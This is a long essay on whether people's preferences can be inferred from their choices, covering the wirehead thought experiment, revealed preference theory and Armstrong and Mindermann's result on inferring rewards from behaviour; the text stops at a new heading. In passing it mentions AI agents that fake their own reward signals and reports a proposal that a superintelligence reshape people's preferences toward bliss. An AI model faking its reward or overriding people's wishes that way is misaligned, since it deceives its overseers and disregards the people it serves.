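# Whether people's preferences can be inferred from their behaviour, and what a wireheaded person's satisfaction shows about what people value

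## The case of the satisfied wirehead and the argument drawn from it

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure by stimulating a person's brain directly, instead of through the food, company, work and other things that normally cause it. Experimenters have done something similar to rats and to people, but a device that keeps its owner in constant pleasure for years remains a thought experiment. The thought experiment is interesting because what a person says beforehand, what they do and what they say afterwards give conflicting evidence about what they want, whereas these usually agree well enough.

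In a hypothetical case, a surgeon offers a woman a brain implant that would keep her in constant pleasure for the rest of her life. The device is safe and will not wear out. She understands the offer and refuses it because she has a daughter to bring up and a business to run, and she does not want to swap them for an electric current in her brain. Someone puts the implant in anyway. A month later she says she is satisfied, and when the surgeon offers to take the device out, she resists.

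Philosophers discussed a version of this case before it had its present name. In 1962, I. J. Good used the rat experiments to argue that hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, leads to absurdity. J. J. C. Smart discussed the same experiments in his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined an "electrode operator" who does his full share of work and then spends a contented evening passing current through his own brain, with no bad after-effects. Smart had no doubt that such a man would be contented and enjoying himself, but he hesitated over how the life looks from outside. People as they are now want other things, such as to write a book or get into a cricket team. They would be displeased to learn that from tomorrow they would have to be electrode operators, even if they knew they would then be perfectly satisfied.

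Smart thought the reverse of this was familiar. Halfway up a mountain in a creaking cable car, he wished fervently that he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would soon feel this way, yet he would have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell him one. So a person can welcome the prospect of a state she will hate while in it, or dread one that will content her, even when she correctly predicts how she will feel.

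The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, which itself drew on the rat experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Telltale Books, in its entry on *Death by Ecstasy*, dates that novella to the January 1969 issue of the magazine *Galaxy*. Niven's wireheads mostly die, because they neglect to look after themselves, and the Jargon File's entry *wirehead*, from a glossary of hacker slang, likewise explains the science-fiction sense as an addict of electrical brain stimulation. The philosophical case leaves the squalor out, so that nobody can object to the implant merely because it would ruin her health. (Writers on artificial intelligence also use "wireheading" for agents that fake their own reward signals, as Brian Tomasik (2014) does, but here a wirehead is always a person.)

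### Choosing, preferring, valuing, enjoying and being well off

Much of the disagreement about the case comes from sliding between five things that usually go together.

In *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander described opening a can of crisps. He could name dozens of foods he liked better, and for most of his life he felt no desire for crisps, but after the first one his motivation to take a second went "through the roof". His opinion of how they tasted had not changed. Someone who keeps reaching into the can is choosing crisps, in the sense of taking one of the options open to them, but that may be all we can infer from the behaviour.

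To prefer an option is to rank it above another, all things considered. Alexander described from memory a poll, discussed by the economist Steven Landsburg, in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. Landsburg concluded that two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters. But if those respondents were telling the truth, they preferred another place and kept choosing New York.

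Valuing something means caring about it in a way one would stand by on reflection, and people value many things besides their own experiences. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's 2010 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, imagined an ardent vegetarian who is forced to eat beef. He likes it so much that he lacks the willpower to stop, but eating it causes him great distress because his values have not changed.

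Enjoying is feeling pleasure in what one is doing or getting. Alexander once tried to write a novel and loved every second of the writing, but he never got past the second chapter because he could not make himself sit down and start. People disagree about whether enjoying something includes wanting it. Smart borrowed from Gilbert Ryle the idea that people enjoy themselves when they are doing something they want to do and don't wish they were doing anything else. For example, a golfer who wishes he were filling in his tax forms is not enjoying his golf. If that is right, anyone who enjoys the implant must want it on while she enjoys it. Sotala disagreed. He thought a person could be wired to enjoy every minute and still want it to stop, or not care whether it went on.

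A person is well off when their life goes well for them. Smart mentions a man who is anxious to catch a bus to get to the dentist on time. A few minutes later, with the drill in his tooth, he wishes he had missed the bus. He is not enjoying himself, and at that moment he would probably choose to be elsewhere, but he is better off for having caught it.

Smart gave a reason not to skip this analysis and simply ask whether the wirehead is happy. He held that calling a man happy mostly describes him, since someone in constant pain or discontent cannot count as happy, but also expresses a favourable attitude to his state of mind. Two observers could therefore agree about everything the woman feels and disagree about whether she is happy, because one would be glad to be in her place and the other would not.

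Her choice to keep the implant is a given in the story, and if the device works as advertised, she enjoys it too. People argue about whether she now values the stimulation, whether she valued it all along, and whether she is better off.

### Three kinds of evidence

An observer who wants to find out what she values can look at her choices and at what she said before and after the operation. Her statements conflict, since she said no beforehand and says yes now. Her choices conflict in the same way, because she turned the surgeon down and now resists having the implant removed. Trusting her actions over her words, as people who distrust talk often hope to do, therefore doesn't settle whether to go by her earlier preferences or her later ones.

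The same goes for a rule of trusting the most recent or best-informed evidence. Either rule would favour the later statement only if there were a further reason to give weight to recency or experience in this case. The two arguments below offer such reasons, one for favouring the later statement and one against.

### The argument from satisfaction

Sotala reported in 2010 that he had often heard this argument and had used it himself before he turned against it. The argument has four premises.

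1. The wireheaded person reports that she is satisfied and wants to continue.
2. Her report is sincere and accurate.
3. A report of this kind shows what a person values.
4. It shows what she valued all along, so her earlier refusal was a mistaken prediction.

Therefore people value wireheading, whatever they say beforehand.

The first premise is part of the story. The second combines two claims, that she is sincere and that she is right about her own state. Jeff Kaufman, in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, noted that a badly aimed device might make people want more stimulation without enjoying it, but he thought it plausible that the engineers could find the right target and produce pleasure, with or without desire. The third premise goes from how she feels to what she values, and the fourth extends that result to the time before the operation. The argument also has an unstated final step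 from one woman to people in general, which works only if nearly anyone with the implant would say what she says.

The argument's appeal is easiest to see in an everyday case. The commenter on Sotala's essay who imagined the vegetarian also imagined someone who does not want to try sushi. A friend persuades, bribes or bullies him into trying it, and he likes it so much that he eats it all the time. Most people would say that he had been wrong about sushi. The wirehead also refuses at first, but someone exposes her to wireheading, and she likes it and wants more. Anyone who thinks that he was mistaken and she was not has to explain how the two cases differ.

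The pseudonymous LessWrong writer muflax gave a more general defence in *Why No Wireheading?* (2011). In muflax's view, people predict which actions will bring rewarding feelings and then pursue those actions. If muflax wanted something and getting it brought no such feeling, muflax would naturally conclude that the prediction was bad or that there had been a swindle, not that muflax valued the thing for its own sake. On this view, people who claim to care about the state of the world are probably confusing it with their feelings about the world they expect. Refusing the implant then looks like another failure to predict what will feel rewarding.

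An older argument also supports trusting the later report. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1863), which Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal (2004) excerpt in *Ethics*, that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers, and that nobody can appeal against the verdict of such judges. The woman has now lived both with and without the current, whereas she had lived only without it when she refused. Mill expected his test to favour the opposite answer in cases like this one, because he thought few people would agree to become a lower animal in exchange for its pleasures. He dismissed the contrary opinion of the fool and the pig because they know only their own side, but that reason does not apply to the woman, who has experienced both.

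The argument has a more careful version. *Welcome to Heaven* (2010), a post by a user called denisbider, began the exchange in which Sotala was writing. It proposed that a benevolent superintelligent machine should keep everyone in permanent bliss. If some people did not want that, the machine could modify their preferences until they did. Another participant, Wei Dai, made the milder suggestion that such a machine might tell people they would prefer to be wireheaded if they knew what it felt like. Sotala first took him to mean that people would prefer it once wired, and then added a correction.

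One of these claims is about a person who has learned something, and the other is about a person a device has acted on. Wei Dai's example was a choice between two ice creams you have never tasted. You pick the red one because you like red, but the machine tells you that you would pick the blue one if you knew the flavours. Sotala agreed that he would switch, since the information helped him get what he already wanted. Premise 4 depends on the implant informing the woman in the same way. The story shows only that she approves of the current while it is running. That supports the premise if having the current amounts to finding out what it is like, but perhaps not otherwise.

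### The argument from refusal

The rival argument uses the same offer but considers how people answer before the operation. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser describes putting the offer to people who told him that all human action aims at pleasure. He asked whether they would let scientists connect their brains to a machine that gave them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could interfere. He found that most people say no. They notice that they also want to visit Costa Rica, have good sex and help the people they love to succeed. Muehlhauser adapted the example from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" of 1974, which offers the experiences of a whole chosen life rather than pleasure alone.

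In steps, the argument is:

1. People who understand the offer, including how pleasant the result would be, decline it.
2. They decline because they want something that the pleasure would not give them.
3. What an informed person gives up pleasure for is something she values.

Therefore people value something other than pleasure.

One person who answered muflax fits the first premise unusually well. They expected that, given access to permanent bliss, they would probably be content to live on it for the rest of their life, but they still preferred to refuse it and create art. According to the argument from satisfaction, people who refuse such bliss wrongly predict how satisfied they would be with it, but this person refused even though they expected to be satisfied.

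Taken literally, the two conclusions are compatible. A person can value pleasure, even pleasure from a wire, and value her daughter and her business too. The conflict is over which she ranks higher. The woman put her old life above the implant when she refused it, and she reverses that ranking when she resists its removal. Kaufman pointed out that the later preference might well be the stronger, since someone who has experienced the stimulation may want it to continue even more than she once wanted to avoid it. Anyone who adds up preferences by strength, and counts future preferences as well as present ones, could therefore rank the implant first without claiming that she ever made a mistake.

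### What one would have to know

Judging the argument from satisfaction requires knowing what the stimulation does. Alexander raised the possibility that a person could go to the trouble of getting wired and not end up happy at all, only very keen to keep the circuit running. Such a person would want to continue but might not be satisfied.

One would also need to know what the woman expected when she refused. A reply to the sushi example on Sotala's essay pointed out that the man who avoids sushi wrongly expects to find it disgusting, whereas a person who turns down the implant may correctly expect to enjoy it immensely. If the woman had thought that the current would bore or hurt her, her refusal would have rested on a mistake like the man's.

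How the implant changed her mind also matters. Wei Dai roughly sorted the ways wants can change. He proposed accepting changes that come from working out the logical consequences of what one already knows, from new evidence, or from correcting an earlier error of reasoning, and rejecting those that come from a fresh error or from brain damage. Whether to accept changes from forgetting or from deliberate physical modification of the brain would depend on the case. An electrode is a deliberate physical modification, but it also gives the person a new experience, so it could fall under two of his headings. One would have to find out how much of her new attitude came from learning what the pleasure is like and how much from the current acting on whatever in her brain produces wants.

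The argument from refusal depends on whether the people who said no believed the terms of the offer or silently added risks such as side effects, fraud and breakdowns. It also depends on whether they would still say no if the device were in front of them. Muehlhauser himself warned that people can be mistaken when they infer their desires from such intuitions, and he went on to look for support in neuroscience.

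Experiments and surveys bear on most of these questions, but perhaps not on whether a contentment she did not want beforehand should count in the implant's favour. Smart thought that two utilitarians who disagreed about what constitutes happiness could recommend very different things for the electrode operator, and that their disagreement would be "simply an ultimate difference in attitude".

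## What choices reveal if the chooser is assumed to be rational

Revealed preference theory is economists' detailed method for inferring what a person prefers from what she does. It assumes that people pick whatever they rank highest among the things they can have. If they do, an observer can learn a person's ranking by watching her choose, without asking her. The woman with the implant is a hard case for this method because she has chosen both ways. But economists designed it to study shoppers' choices, and it is easiest to see what the method can do there.

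Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938, when economists explained demand by utility, which nobody could observe. According to *GARP for Kids*, a study of how consistently children choose, Samuelson showed that one could think about rational choice using only observable data.

### From purchases to a ranking

In a shop that sells two goods, (2, 4) stands for a bundle with two units of the first and four of the second. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost her the same or less, economists say x is "revealed preferred" to y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have taken y and had money left over. With p for the prices, x is revealed preferred to y when p·x ≥ p·y, and strictly so when p·x > p·y.

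One day the prices are 1 and 2, and the shopper buys (2, 4) for 10. She could have bought (4, 2) for 8, so she strictly prefers (2, 4). On another day the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys (4, 2) for 10 when (2, 4) would have cost 8, which implies that she strictly prefers (4, 2). No ranking can put each bundle above the other, so these two purchases cannot both come from a shopper who always picks the bundle she ranks highest among those she can afford.

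Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out direct reversals like this one but misses longer loops. For example, Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, imagine a person who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Any two of these preferences are consistent, but no ranking fits all three. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out loops of any length with what economists now call the strong axiom, and proved that the resulting theory was logically equivalent to the ordinary theory of utility.

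Stanley Wong reports in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006) that economists generally think Houthakker's proof brought Samuelson's programme to a successful conclusion, but Wong disputed that. If it was a success, it was an odd one, because Samuelson had set out to dispense with utility and Houthakker showed that his theory was equivalent to one that uses it.

Sydney Afriat worked out what follows from a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone ever observes. He first circulated the result in a discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), and published it in a journal in 1967. His theorem uses a condition that economists now call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A list of purchases violates this condition if it contains a chain of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next, in which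 the last is *strictly* revealed preferred to the first.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state and prove the theorem. A list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function gives every purchase at least as high a number as anything else the shopper could have afforded that day. A shopper with such a function must satisfy the axiom, because otherwise the first bundle in the chain would have more utility than itself. Surprisingly, satisfying the axiom is also enough to guarantee that such a function exists.

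To construct one, look for a utility level u for each purchase and a positive number λ, roughly the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

For the shopper above, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and also u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each bundle would need to have less utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

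Now suppose she had bought (6, 2) at prices 1 and 2, and (2, 6) at prices 2 and 1. She still spends 10 each time, but the other bundle would have cost 14. She never rejects a bundle she could have bought for 10, so there is no loop. Afriat's method then gives a utility function such as the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. Each purchase has a utility of 10, the most she could have got for her money.

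### What Afriat's theorem leaves open

This function ranks (6, 2) and (2, 6) as equally good. But the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1 fits the same two purchases and ranks (2, 6) higher. Adding the 1 to a + 2b instead would rank (6, 2) higher. So even if a shopper is perfectly consistent, an observer may be unable to tell which of two bundles she prefers. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but only among things she has the chance to buy.

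The theorem also depends on an assumption about what people want. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function fits any list of purchases whatever, including the inconsistent one. A shopper who is indifferent between all bundles has no reason not to buy any of them. To get a testable theory, economists have to assume something more, for instance that she always prefers having more of every good. That is plausible for groceries, but her purchases are not what makes it plausible. (If one also stops assuming that people choose well, any behaviour fits any preferences.)

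We also have to assume that the shopper's ranking stays the same throughout. If her purchases violate the axiom, either her preferences changed between the two days or she failed to choose what she ranked highest, and we can't tell which from the purchases. Similarly, we can't tell from the choices of the woman with the implant alone whether her preferences have changed or she no longer acts on them.

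Even when a utility function fits a person's choices, it doesn't show why they made them or whether they benefited. Suppose a man shops for an elderly neighbour and buys what she would have chosen. His purchases may be consistent, and the utility function inferred from them will describe her tastes. It won't show whether he shops for her out of kindness or for money, or whether he gains anything by it.

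Philosophers also use the word "utility" for pleasure or for what is good, so its meanings are easy to confuse. In *Are wireheads happy?*, Scott Alexander wrote that if you choose X over Y, then X has higher utility by definition. He saw this as a problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise utility. A commenter objected that he was using one word for two things, and Alexander agreed.

### Duty, hidden motives and false beliefs

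Amartya Sen's best-known criticism, from 1977, concerns people who act from what he called commitment. They do something because they think they ought to, even when they expect to be worse off for it. Anyone who infers their welfare from these choices will get it wrong.

Sen later gave an example in which a polite choice also violates the consistency conditions. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, but she isn't being irrational.

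The usual reply is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another, so the guest's choices don't conflict. I think most people would accept this, but an observer needs to know something about manners to see that this difference matters to the guest and the colour of the basket does not. If any difference could make two options distinct, no one would face the same choice twice, and no choices could be inconsistent.

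In *On Sense and Preference*, James Fanciullo discusses a similar case, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. We could naturally say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo therefore separates two senses of "preference". Jill's "behavioural" preference takes account of everything that moved her, including the promise, whereas her "genuine" preference counts only what attracts or repels her. If a preference is a ranking all things considered, Jill's choice reveals one, but it doesn't reveal which drink she would have enjoyed more, or that the water made her better off.

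A related problem is that people's motives can be hidden. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Timur Kuran considers a man who joins a riot against the government. The man's action shows that he would rather riot than not, which Kuran calls a truism. It does not follow that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out.

Hausman's main objection is that an observer can't infer what people want from what they do without knowing what they believe. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, but she is alive and he could have had a life with her. An observer who looked only at the options he really had would infer that he preferred death to life with Juliet, when in fact he preferred life with her.

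### Can economists do without psychology?

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the method by narrowing its purpose. They argued that economists and psychologists ask different questions. When economists model a shopper as maximising utility, they make a claim only about what she will buy, so evidence about her brain cannot refute the model.

Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), agreed with the general principle that evidence from one field can be irrelevant to a theory in another. For example, we could dismiss at once a claim that a study of cats had disproved a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer treated economics almost as if it were separate from psychology by definition. Burkhard Schipper argued in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than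 choices, because their theories have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

Gul and Pesendorfer's defence works best for predicting purchases and is little help with the woman and her implant. If "she prefers the implant" means only that she keeps choosing it, the statement cannot be evidence that she cares about it.

Johanna Thoma's more conciliatory *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists must appeal to beliefs, but only to specify the options a person is choosing between. Romeo, for example, believed Juliet was dead, so he chose between death and a life without her. Once the economist has described the options correctly, a person's preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in what they choose or would choose.

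Hausman replied that this gives up a lot, because two people may do exactly the same thing while choosing between different options, so an observer can no longer tell from their behaviour what they chose. He also pointed out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses how to mark a ballot, but the preference that explains her vote is about who wins. Greaves and Lederman borrow a simpler example from Kenneth Arrow, of a sick person who would prefer to be well but can do nothing about it. Thoma can appeal to what such people would choose if they could, but Hausman answered that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental state.

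Philosophers still disagree about this. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers the separate charge that revealed preferences merely redescribe choices and so cannot explain them. In *The specter of revealed preference theory*, Beck (2024) argues that the recent defences all fail. But both Thoma and Hausman accept that behaviour must be combined with some knowledge of how the chooser sees her options. In the woman's case, that means knowing whether she now thinks of removal as getting her old life back or as losing the best thing that ever happened to her.

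### The New Yorkers who say they would rather leave

Landsburg jokes that these New Yorkers must be lying, since they are free to go. That follows only if the poll and the choice concern the same options. A respondent thinking of Portland may imagine living there with a job like her present one and her friends nearby. If she moved, she would have to pay for the move, look for work and leave her mother behind. She can consistently prefer the imagined Portland to New York, and New York to the move she could really make. Her staying is evidence for the second preference but not against the first. She might also stay because she wrongly believes that nobody in Portland would hire her, as in Romeo's case, or because she promised her mother she would stay, as in Jill's.

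People may prefer an option that no individual can choose alone. Alexander's examples include people who say they care about the environment but pollute anyway. A commenter objected that one person's pollution doesn't ruin the environment, and that solving the problem takes collective agreement and enforcement. Someone can therefore want everyone to stop polluting, and would vote for that, without wanting to be the only one who stops. A Norwegian reader gave a similar reason for supporting high taxes but not donating the difference when taxes are low.

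Alexander's own reply was that what people enjoy can differ from what they are motivated to do, as it did with his novel. A man might enjoy time with his family more than his iPhone and still work overtime to pay for the phone. Alexander thought this could be a "hijacking" of the man's true preferences as much as a revelation of them. Calling it a hijacking assumes that enjoyment is a better guide to his true preferences than motivation. One of Alexander's readers disagreed, and would rather have what they wanted than what would make them happy. They had looked at research on happiness, and the life recommended there, with peaceful hobbies and fewer stressful goals such as a strenuous career or parenthood, did not appeal to them.

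Landsburg is right that people give up nothing by answering a pollster and sometimes say things to look good. If a New Yorker knew she could move cheaply, had nothing to keep her there and still stayed for twenty years, one might reasonably doubt what she told the pollster. Even then, she might only have been putting off the move.

### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

These objections would matter less if people's choices at least met the consistency conditions. Reinhard Sippel tested this in a controlled experiment in which subjects consumed the goods they chose, and found that their choices often violated the conditions.

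One way to explain inconsistent choices is to treat them as small mistakes. In 1973 Afriat proposed measuring how much of her budget a person would have to be wasting for her choices to fit stable preferences. The inconsistent shopper spent 10 each time, when the other bundle cost 8. If we infer a strict preference only over bundles that cost less than 80% of what she spent, the contradiction disappears. Her purchases are therefore compatible with stable preferences and a tolerance for wasting a fifth of her money.

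Researchers in machine learning use a related model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. In this model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best option. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by one unit, she picks it about 73% of the time. An observer who sees enough of her choices can then work out how she ranks the options, even though some of those choices conflict.

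This works if her mistakes are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people are swayed by how a question is framed, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. If a person makes the same mistake every time, the model will count it as a preference. The woman presumably refuses every time the surgeon offers to remove the implant, so treating her choices as noisy would not help to decide whether refusing is a mistake.

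In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave up on finding a single utility function and ranked x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The choices they consider can differ in the options on offer and in circumstances, such as which option is listed first, that affect behaviour but that the observer thinks should not affect welfare. The method gives no ranking when the person's choices conflict. It would not rank (2, 4) above or below (4, 2), because the shopper has bought each when she could have had the other.

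The method lets an economist make some judgements about welfare without explaining away every inconsistency, but the more people's choices conflict, the fewer options it can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to discard some choices, for instance when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In the woman's case, the method gives no ranking unless one discards either her refusal or her later resistance. One could discard the refusal because she had never felt the current, or the resistance because the current may be causing it. The method gives no way to decide which of these is a good reason.

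Other economists look for "latent" preferences, the ones a person would act on if she made no errors. This works well in simple cases. Greaves and Lederman describe Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train. He prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes he has to, when half past six would be early enough. Once he knows this, he will prefer to leave later, and nobody would say that leaving at six was better for him.

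Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that many choices have no latent preference behind them for economists to discover. In their view, economists who look for latent preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. A man in a cafeteria might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he had perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still want whichever he saw first, without making any error of fact or logic. If so, he has no latent preference between cake and fruit.

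Correcting a person's errors seems to reveal a preference only when the errors get in the way of an aim the person already has. A defender of latent preferences could reply that Ahmed plainly has one, but Ahmed already wants to catch the train and is wrong about how to do it. The man in the cafeteria may have no further aim, such as losing weight, that would settle what he should eat.

Fanciullo also worries that even if there is a perfectly rational version of a person, its interests might differ so much from hers that satisfying its preferences would leave her indifferent or deeply upset. We also cannot simply stipulate that a rational person would want only worthwhile things. Greaves and Lederman point out that if we rule out, say, a life spent counting blades of grass because it is objectively worthless, we are using a theory of what is good to settle what preferences were supposed to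 settle. The same objection applies if we rule out a wireheaded life for that reason.

Theorists disagree about whether correcting a person's errors is allowed to change her fundamental values. If it is not, the woman's refusal reflects her latent preference, because she understood the offer and was not mistaken about how to get what she cared about. If it is, and if feeling the current counts as gaining information, her later approval could reflect that preference instead.

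## Why behaviour alone fits any set of preferences

Revealed preference theory assumes that people choose well. Without that assumption, an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how good she is at getting it from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine both.

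In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer program watches someone act and works out a reward function, which is a rule that gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers who use this method usually assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random mistakes.

A smoker lights a cigarette whenever she craves one, but whenever a friend asks, she says she would like to quit. Perhaps she wants both to smoke and to have her friends' approval, and acts rationally to get both. Perhaps she wants to quit but lacks self-control. She might even want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to act on what she wants, though nobody would believe this.

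### Policies, planners and compatible pairs

A policy, written π, is a complete list of what a person does in each situation. In this example, the smoker's policy is to light up when she has a craving and to talk of quitting when asked. A planner p is the process that turns a reward function R into a policy, so it includes her good sense and any biases or weaknesses. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if together they produce the policy she actually follows, so that p(R) = π.

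To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observers already know the smoker's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up. The observers can predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would teach them nothing. They only have to find the right compatible pair.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. For example, the claim that the smoker wants only to sing opera is consistent with her behaviour if her planner makes her light up and talk of quitting whatever her goals are.

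Conversely, if a planner can produce her policy, some reward function will make it do so. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced it.

The same gap appears if the observers reason with probabilities. To say how likely her behaviour would be if she wanted to quit, they have to consider every planner she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

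The last term, how likely each planner was to begin with, doesn't come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Three explanations that fit anyone

Anyone can construct compatible pairs besides those in the proof from a policy, without knowing anything about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three of these "degenerate" pairs. These pairs help answer the objection that the proof may look like a trick, since nobody thinks that a person's goals make no difference to what she does.

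One account combines the indifferent planner from the proof with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the smoker wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway.

Another uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the smoker does and 0 to everything else. Lighting up when she craves a cigarette has a reward of 1 and resisting has 0, so the planner lights up. On this account she is perfectly rational and gets everything she wants.

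The remaining pair reverses both parts. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the *lowest* reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does. Lighting up now gets −1 and holding out gets 0, so this planner also lights up. Under this pair, she wants to do anything except what she does, so she always fails to act on her preferences.

Choosing the wrong pair could be costly. Suppose a machine is going to act for the smoker. Its regret is the difference between what she would get from the best policy and what she gets from the machine's policy m, both measured by her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann took over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for machines that see a corrupted version of their reward:

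max_R Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ max_{m′,R} Reg(m′, R).

In words, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

The half comes from comparing a reward function with its opposite. Under some reward function R, let the best policy be worth B, the worst W and the machine's policy V. If R is what she wants, the machine's regret is B − V. If she wants the opposite, every value changes sign, and the regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one is half of that or more. For example, suppose the machine can either buy her cigarettes or throw them away, and each action is worth 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. Either choice has a regret of 2 if it is wrong. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants.

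This bounds the worst case but doesn't show how likely it is. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one referee thought that this part added little to Everitt's theorem and advised emphasising simplicity, where the result was new.

### Why it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but general relativity is simpler. Someone who believed in the angels would make the same predictions, so their choice of theory would hardly matter. Rival explanations of the smoker's behaviour also make the same predictions,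 but a machine would buy her cigarettes or throw them away depending on which explanation it adopted.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of each one. If a program writes out a compatible pair, we can make it output the smoker's behaviour by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair, including the correct one, can be much simpler than her behaviour.

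Conversely, adding a few lines to a program for her behaviour will produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines give 1 to what she does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest number. So the degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than her behaviour, and therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest possible explanation of it.

How large "slightly" is depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of the smoker and every other account takes a million symbols. The paper therefore calls a language "c-reasonable" if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or reversing the signs of both its parts, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c. In such a language, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is provably at most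 c longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair.

What makes a language reasonable is an old open problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition for how small the constant c should be. The NeurIPS referee complained that if c was large, an enormous number of pairs would count as among the simplest. In ordinary programming languages c is probably small, because the conversions only involve steps like finding a maximum or adding a minus sign.

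Suppose the smoker really wants to quit, keep her job and see her friends, and pursues these goals sensibly except when she craves a cigarette. On the opposite account, she wants to smoke, get fired and lose her friends, but she acts against those goals except when a craving disrupts her planning and she smokes. This account also fits all her behaviour and, under the same assumption about language, is about as simple as the true one. Favouring simpler accounts therefore can't reliably distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

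Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the correct explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a realistic account of a person must include a lot of detail about her biases. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of the effect for each good.

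Even if these details are already in her behaviour and so add no information, the paper argues that people must still decide which parts of the behaviour to count as bias, and that they decide differently. In a 1984 study, for instance, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. An account that specifies which parts are bias therefore contains information that her behaviour does not. This argument is plausible but not a proof. The NeurIPS referee at first called a version of it a strong assumption that the draft did not justify, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

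If the conjecture is true, preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong one. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its program. If the correct account of the smoker needs a program a hundred bits longer than the greedy one, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Both accounts fit her behaviour perfectly, so no observation of it can make up the difference.

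Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Some people had suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But one could still treat the smoker as indifferent on some days and greedy on the others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion the rule required.

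### Building in known biases

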